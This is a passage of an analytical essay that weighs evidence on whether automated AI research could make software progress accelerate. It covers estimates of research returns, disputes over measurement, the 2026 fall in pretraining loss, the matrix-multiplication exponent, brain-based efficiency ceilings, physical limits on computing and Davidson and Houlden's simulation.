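The λ of 1.40 is much less cautious, since it means that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. Their data constrain the ratio of λ to β more tightly than either value separately, but the speed of acceleration depends on the difference between the two. If λ were 0.6, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and r were still 1.4, each doubling would take 89 percent as long as the last. The tenfold speed-up would then need about 20 doublings and take roughly three years.

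Growth might not accelerate if compute for experiments stays fixed. If labour and compute combine as in Davidson and Houlden's model, λα/β would then have to be above 1 for growth to accelerate. With Chan and colleagues' averages, this requires labour's weight in research, α, to be more than 72 percent. Davidson and Houlden give it 50 percent, and Ho and Whitfill about 33 percent. Chan and colleagues discuss this bottleneck separately and call the evidence on it mixed.

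### Problems with the measurements

Counting authors requires deciding which research belongs to a field. Language models use residual connections, a technique from computer vision research, but a count limited to language papers leaves that research out. If half of the useful ideas came from neighbouring fields whose research grew only half as fast, total effort would have grown three-quarters as fast as the count, and the true r would be a third higher than the estimate.

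Counting only the staff of AI companies causes a similar problem. Company staff grew quickly from a small base, while academic research, which the companies also used, probably grew more slowly. Including academics would raise r. But it is unclear how much weight they should get, because many ideas from universities may not work at the scale of the largest models.

Correcting for the growth of compute lowers the estimate of r. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware let researchers try more complex ideas. The size of the correction depends on how much weight compute gets. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which gives compute a weight of 59 percent. Ho and Whitfill also made a fuller calculation, which gives 75 percent. It counts only research staff, includes their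 shares in the company and covers more of its research spending. Using their growth rates, r for a closed loop with fixed compute is 0.4 with the first weight and 0.2 with the second. Both are far below 1, so the exact weight matters less than whether the formula is right, in particular whether better software also reduces the compute that experiments need.

Some algorithms improve efficiency only at large scales. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, saves a lot of compute in large training runs but relatively little in small ones, so past returns may overstate what researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of computers.

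Running efficiency would also be a better measure of output than training efficiency, because the number of AI researchers in a closed loop depends on how much compute it takes to run a model. OpenAI measured both for image recognition, and they improved at nearly the same rate. Running efficiency doubled every 15 months between 2012 and 2017, and training efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019.

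Language models may be different. Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months, while an informal analysis found that the cost of running a model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months. Forethought, which cites both figures, chose a doubling time between them of about 6 months for both training and running. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which the price of reaching various levels of ability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. If software explained the whole fall, the staff growth of 86 percent a year would imply an r between 2.6 and 7.9. But cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also lower prices, and nobody has separated these effects well enough to rely on the price data.

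The estimates may also stop applying when the workforce becomes much larger. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million human researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's models. The historical data come from far smaller groups of people, so even a perfect estimate of λ for those groups might not hold for a hundred million copies of one system.

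Ho and Whitfill doubt that more statistical work on the same records will help much, and propose three kinds of experiment. The first would separate the effect of better training data from that of better algorithms. If data explained most of the progress, an explosion driven by software alone would look less likely, although AI systems might also learn to produce better data. In the second, an organisation would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare their progress. The third would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones.

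The experiment with random compute budgets would probably be the most useful, since assumptions about compute change r by up to a factor of three. If researchers with a tenth of the usual compute achieved nearly as much as their colleagues, labour should get most of the weight, and the high estimates of r would be much more plausible. The third experiment is harder to run, because testing an algorithm at the scale of the largest models takes as much compute as training one, so only a few companies could do it.

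### Naam's case for steep diminishing returns

Many sceptics base their arguments on the enormous resources that AI progress already consumes. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, on the best current data.

Naam expects AI to keep improving very fast compared with almost any other technology. But he argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that laboratories may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing. He also argues that benchmarks make AI research look easier than it is, that measured progress shows no runaway acceleration, and that OpenAI's own data point to a weak feedback loop.

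If Naam's figure describes today's loop, then the returns ratio multiplied by the feedback strength, rf, is between 0.1 and 0.2. Feedback that weak would raise the long-run growth rate by only 11 to 25 percent. Cunningham and colleagues' figures put rf at about 0.6, so doubling the strength of their loop would be more than enough to make growth accelerate.

A weak loop today could mean either that r is low or that f is low because AI still does little of the research. Suppose rf is 0.15. If f is 0.1, r is 1.5, and progress would accelerate once automation raised f to 1. If f is 0.5, r is only 0.3, and progress would slow down even after full automation. Predicting what happens in a closed loop from Naam's figure therefore requires an estimate of how much AI already contributes.

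The exponential growth in resources doesn't settle the question either. At r = 2, software growth of 100 percent a year requires research effort to grow by 50 percent a year, which is also exponential. Naam's argument would be stronger if resources had grown faster than the software they improved. OpenAI's figures give him some support, because staff and compute together grew slightly faster than software, although staff alone grew more slowly.

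The lack of runaway growth so far is to be expected while rf is below 1. Chan and colleagues agree that AI's productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay, called himself agnostic because the case rests on so many assumptions.

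### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Two months after Naam's essay, OpenAI published data on pretraining that showed a sharp acceleration. Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model, when it learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), released loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. He released them because he wants AI developers to use loss as a common measure when they set safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

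This doesn't mean that software efficiency is growing seven times as fast. Equal falls in loss don't represent equal gains in efficiency, because each one usually takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. To estimate r, researchers would have to work out how much extra compute the older software would have needed to reach each new loss, then remove the part that came from larger training runs. The remainder would be the growth in software efficiency, which they would then divide by the growth in research effort.

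The same rate of progress can imply very different values of r, depending on how fast research effort is growing. Suppose software efficiency grew steadily by 300 percent a year. If research effort were growing by 150 percent a year, r would be 2. If AI systems had raised the growth of effort to 600 percent a year, r would be 0.5.

A one-off increase in effort makes a short burst of progress even harder to interpret. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, new tools that make every researcher seven times as productive also make software progress seven times as fast at first, whatever r is. If effort then stays constant, r determines how quickly growth slows. Each doubling of software lowers the growth rate by 29 percent at r = 2 and by 75 percent at r = 0.5. Researchers therefore need to know both what caused the jump and how long it lasted.

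The cause may have had little to do with AI improving itself. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that the break coincides with an OpenAI model called Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. According to gw, OpenAI had also failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years. The sudden fall could then have come from ordinary human research and several postponed increases in scale, all arriving within a few months. gw doesn't claim to know this is right, but argues that it should be the default explanation until someone rules it out.

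If gw is right, the delay made progress before February 2026 look slower than it was and progress afterwards look faster, so the average over the whole period would be a better guide than either slope.

A similar question has come up about broader measures of ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024 and continued since, compared OpenAI and Anthropic on this index. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, a change many people credited to coding agents. But each company had sped up only once, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have benefited later from the same method, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. That would be a one-off gain from a new technique rather than a sign that the feedback loop had strengthened.

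Pretraining loss can't capture gains of that kind. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in December and noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Reasoning models could therefore make AI much more capable in 2024 and 2025 while the loss of the underlying models hardly changed. An estimate of r based on loss alone would miss much of the output of AI research, even with perfect data on research effort.

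Better estimates will depend largely on information that only AI companies have. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide their research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Voluntary access has provided less information than this. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to combine it.

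## How far AI software is from its limits, and how much acceleration that allows

Even a good estimate of r describes the returns to research at only one moment. How long growth can accelerate also depends on how much improvement is still possible, which three kinds of limit restrict. Mathematicians can prove that a particular calculation takes at least a certain amount of work. A fixed stock of computers can do only so much in practice, whatever software it runs. Physics limits how good computers can become.

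### Matrix multiplication and the exponent 9/4

AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer contains n² numbers. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 2.

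In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is possible for matrix multiplication. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) reached the same exponent with an explicit algorithm. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proved that no combination of the main ingredients of OpenAI's proof could give a lower exponent, but left open whether a different method could. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof, which it had formalised in the proof checker Lean, that no method can give an exponent below 9/4, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

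Ignoring constant factors, the schoolbook method takes a trillion steps to multiply two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns. An exponent of 2.371 reduces this to about 3 billion, and 9/4 to 1 billion. An exponent of 2 would have reduced it to 100 million, so the proof rules out a further tenfold saving at this size and larger savings for larger matrices.

If output is measured by this exponent, r is now zero, because research can't lower the exponent any further. This result doesn't carry over to AI software as a whole. The theorem describes how the number of arithmetic operations grows as matrices become very large, and Maier expects no change in practical computing. Methods with very low exponents usually save work only on matrices far larger than anyone uses.

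Developers can also design a model that needs fewer multiplications, train it on better data or store its numbers with fewer digits, and the theorem limits none of these. Even for matrix multiplication, the limit depends on the matrices' shape. Amanov and colleagues show that multiplying an n-by-√n matrix by a √n-by-n one takes only about n² steps, roughly as many as there are numbers in the answer.

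### Estimating the ceiling at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude

No theorem gives a ceiling for AI software as a whole, but Davidson and Houlden estimated one in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by comparing AI with the human brain. They concluded that when AI first becomes able to do all AI research, training efficiency will still be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude below its ceiling.

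The first part of the estimate is how much less efficiently AI learns than humans do. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human lifetime of learning is equivalent to about 10^24 arithmetic operations. They assume that the first fully automated AI researcher will need 10^28 operations to train and, once trained, will do as much as a human expert with the same amount of computation. Its training would therefore be 10,000 times, or 4 orders of magnitude, less efficient than a person's. They call this "a very toy calculation" and widen the estimate to between 2 and 6 orders of magnitude.

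The gap depends on how much computation it takes to train the first such system. If training took 10^26 operations, the system would be only 2 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, and if it took 10^30, it would be 6 orders of magnitude less efficient. A less efficient first system would therefore leave more room for improvement.

The second part covers how far learning could improve beyond the human level. The table lists the possible gains and what supports them.

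| Source of improvement | Possible gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of that size | 10 to 100,000 times | Extrapolation from language models |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times | Rough estimate of how people spend their time |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times | Guess |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | Guess |
| Combining the traits of the ablest people | 3 to 10 times | Guess based on how much people differ |
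| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times | Guess |
| Direct communication between AI systems | 3 to 10 times | Guess |

The gain from more data has the most evidence behind it. The Chinchilla study of language models found that a model makes the best use of computing power when it trains on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, which play a similar role, but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years if it receives one every second. By the Chinchilla rule, it should have had about two million times as much.

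If the rule applied to brains, a smaller brain given far more data could learn to perform equally well with about 30,000 times less computation. Evolution plausibly fell short in this way, because no animal lives for the thousands of years that so much learning would take. But brains are built differently from language models and may follow a different rule.

Multiplying the lowest figures in the table gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the highest gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and that some of the gains might overlap, so they lowered it to 10. Another reason to lower it is that, if the gains are independent of each other, all seven are unlikely to be at the top of their ranges. For the same reason, they are unlikely to all be at the bottom, so 4 may be too low.

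A few months earlier, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) had put the total at 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13 instead of 11. Much of the difference comes from the top of its range for gains beyond human learning, which was 12 orders of magnitude rather than 10.

The estimate describes how much software could improve with the same training computation, not how much computation it could save. If the upper figure applied to savings, developers could train an expert AI researcher with 10^12 operations, about what a modern phone can do in a second, but Davidson and Houlden don't claim that this is possible.

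### Doubts about so large a gain

No one has measured an improvement close to this size. Davidson and Houlden note that the training efficiency for matching GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, rose by a factor of about 100 in three years, and that Epoch AI found no examples of much larger gains over any period. The low end of Davidson and Houlden's range is 10,000 times larger than the GPT-2 gain.

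However, the record is short, and a study of how much less computation developers need to match an old model could miss improvements that only make the best models more capable. The lack of larger gains is a good reason to doubt the top of the range, but it is weaker evidence against a gain of 6 orders of magnitude, which would take about nine years at the pace measured for GPT-2.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect a software explosion to run out much sooner. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that it would end after less than one order of magnitude if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) were 0.7, the figure for labour and capital in American manufacturing.

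Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1. If σ were 0.7 and their other median assumptions held, progress would speed up by about 2 percent, then start to slow after little more than one doubling of software. By the time software was ten times as good, progress would be about 5 percent slower than at the start. After a millionfold improvement, it would be a twelfth as fast as at the start.

In this argument, software could still be ten orders of magnitude from its limits, but scarce compute would make researchers improve it slowly until they had more computers. The argument is much weaker if, as Davidson has argued, better software also reduces the compute that experiments need.

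Erdil and Barnett also note that programming tools have already automated a lot of research work without causing an explosion. This is weak evidence about a closed loop, since partial automation can leave feedback too weak for growth to accelerate even when r is above 1. More relevant is their observation that experimental compute and software efficiency have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that researchers need compute to make progress. They accept that the evidence is too poor to rule out a σ of 1 or more.

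### Landauer's limit on computers

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, according to *Bits per joule*.

Comparing this with real chips requires an estimate of how many bits an arithmetic operation erases. Davidson and colleagues consider an operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one, which erases 8 bits, and they allow for about two more bits in the intermediate steps. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) makes a similar comparison for 32-bit numbers, which need more energy.

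The energy-efficiency limit of CMOS, the transistor technology behind nearly all current processors, is more relevant in the near term. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates this limit from the energy that chips use to switch transistors and send signals along their wires.

| Limit | Least energy per operation | Chips used for comparison | Room for improvement |
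|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit, 32-bit numbers | 10^−19 joules | 10^−11 joules | 100 million times |
| Landauer's limit, 8-bit numbers | 3 × 10^−20 joules | 10^−13 joules | 3 million times |
| Present transistor technology, 16-bit numbers | 3 × 10^−15 joules | 7 × 10^−13 joules | about 200 times |

The last figure compares the median estimate from Ho and colleagues with Nvidia's H100 chip. The full range is 50 to 1,000 times. Reaching Landauer's limit would take technology that nobody has yet built at scale. Computers could in principle use even less energy than that limit with reversible computing, which performs calculations without erasing information.

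### More hardware, on a slower loop

The software ceiling applies to a fixed stock of computers, so adding or improving computers raises it. A hundred times as many chips could run at least a hundred times as many copies of the best possible AI researcher, and might run a better one. The extra chips would also let researchers try experiments at sizes nobody had explored.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that better chips could add about 6 orders of magnitude to the 13 from software. Making more chips could add about 5 more with the energy available on Earth. They get that figure by assuming that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise a hundredfold, from between 0.1 and 0.3 percent, and that solar power on Earth could raise total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

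These gains would normally take much longer than gains in software. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take about 15 years and a 3-million-fold improvement about 43. AI could speed up chip design, but companies would still have to build and equip factories. Erdil and Barnett argue that AI could greatly accelerate this work only if companies used AI throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in the industries that supply that chain.

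Many of the machines in those industries have little room to become more efficient. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding points out that electric motors and pumps are already about 90 percent efficient, and that the best solar panels convert more than 40 percent of sunlight into electricity. A motor at 90 percent can produce at most 11 percent more work from the same electricity, and a panel at 40 percent can produce at most two and a half times as much electricity from the same sunlight.

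Other technologies are much further from their limits. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, an ideal heat pump could deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, while real ones deliver about 4. Crops in a typical field turn about 0.1 percent of the sunlight into food. Vinding accepts that motors and pumps are not typical of all technology.

Vinding's examples are particularly unlike computers, which could become millions of times more efficient before reaching Landauer's limit. They are more relevant to how quickly the rest of the economy could supply new chips. Even there, a limit on efficiency doesn't limit quantity, because a factory that can't improve its motors can install more of them.

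### Fitting three years of progress into one

Davidson and Houlden combined their estimates in a simulation of what happens after AI takes over all AI research. They held compute fixed and drew the other inputs at random from their ranges. In 57 percent of the runs, AI made at least three years of progress within one year, and in 18 percent it made at least ten. They round these figures to 60 and 20 percent and warn against trusting the exact numbers.

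"Three years of AI progress" here means the amount of progress that better software and more compute together recently produced in three years. Davidson and Houlden assume that each supplied half, so with compute fixed, software has to make six years' worth of progress at its recent pace. About three years passed between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT, and another three between that version and OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

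The simulation begins with a jump in speed when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden suppose that 30 equally able AI systems replace each human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much research labour. Their economic model implies that this would make software progress only about 15 times as fast, because the systems duplicate some of each other's work and have no extra compute for experiments. Surveys of AI researchers suggested a speed-up of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

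Their other median assumptions are an r of 1.2, after correcting for fixed compute, and a ceiling 11 years of AI progress away, counting each order of magnitude as one year. The next table shows what their formula gives when one input is changed at a time.

| Inputs | AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|
| All at their medians | 4.4 years |
| Initial speed-up of 2 | 1.1 years |
| Initial speed-up of 32 | 6.7 years |
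| r starts at 0.6 | 1.5 years |
| r starts at 2.4 | 10 years |
| Ceiling 6 years of progress away | 3.4 years |
| Ceiling 16 years of progress away | 5.2 years |

Doubling the initial speed makes the whole process happen twice as fast. But raising the speed-up from 8 to 32 increases first-year progress by only about half, because software gets closer to its ceiling and r falls further.

The starting value of r has a large effect because it determines both how strongly progress accelerates and for how long. If r starts at 2.4, progress accelerates for more than half the distance to the ceiling. The fastest doubling of software then takes less than five hours, which no laboratory could achieve if each doubling required a new training run.

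Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which developers use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs as progress speeds up. The chance of three years of progress in one year remained at 57 percent, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year was 19 percent. This version sets no minimum length for a training run, so it doesn't cover the case in which runs can't get any shorter.

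Another version has AI speed up research gradually before taking it over completely. It starts with software further from its ceiling and uses a higher r, because researchers have not yet made the improvements that would come before full automation. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 percent, while the chance of three years' progress in one year changes little, at 59 percent.

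In the table, the distance to the ceiling has less effect than r because progress starts to slow long before software reaches the ceiling. The distance matters more for the extreme outcomes. If the ceiling is only six years of progress away, software can't make ten years of progress, however high r is.

### A distant ceiling with r barely above 1

In the median case, most of the first year's progress comes from the initial jump rather than from acceleration. If software kept improving steadily at eight times its old pace, the first year would bring 4 years of AI progress. Feedback raises this to only 4.4 years.

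This is because each doubling is only slightly faster than the last. At Davidson and Houlden's median values, the second doubling takes about 97 percent as long as the first. They assume that r falls steadily as software approaches its ceiling, and it drops below 1 only a sixth of the way there. Progress is fastest after about five months, when it is only a third faster than just after the jump. Even if the ceiling is 16 years of progress away, the pace peaks at about one and a half times its starting level.

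A distant ceiling leaves room for large advances in software even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. If r were exactly 1 all the way to the median ceiling, progress would stay at the same pace after the initial speed-up. Software would then advance by the equivalent of 11 years of AI progress in less than three years if the initial speed-up were 8, or in 11 years if it were 2.

Small gains in speed can also add up if r stays above 1. If r remained at 1.2 until software reached the median ceiling, progress would end up about 20 times as fast as just after the jump, and all 11 years' worth of it would take less than 11 months. Nobody has data from close enough to the ceiling to show whether r would stay at 1.2 or fall steadily.
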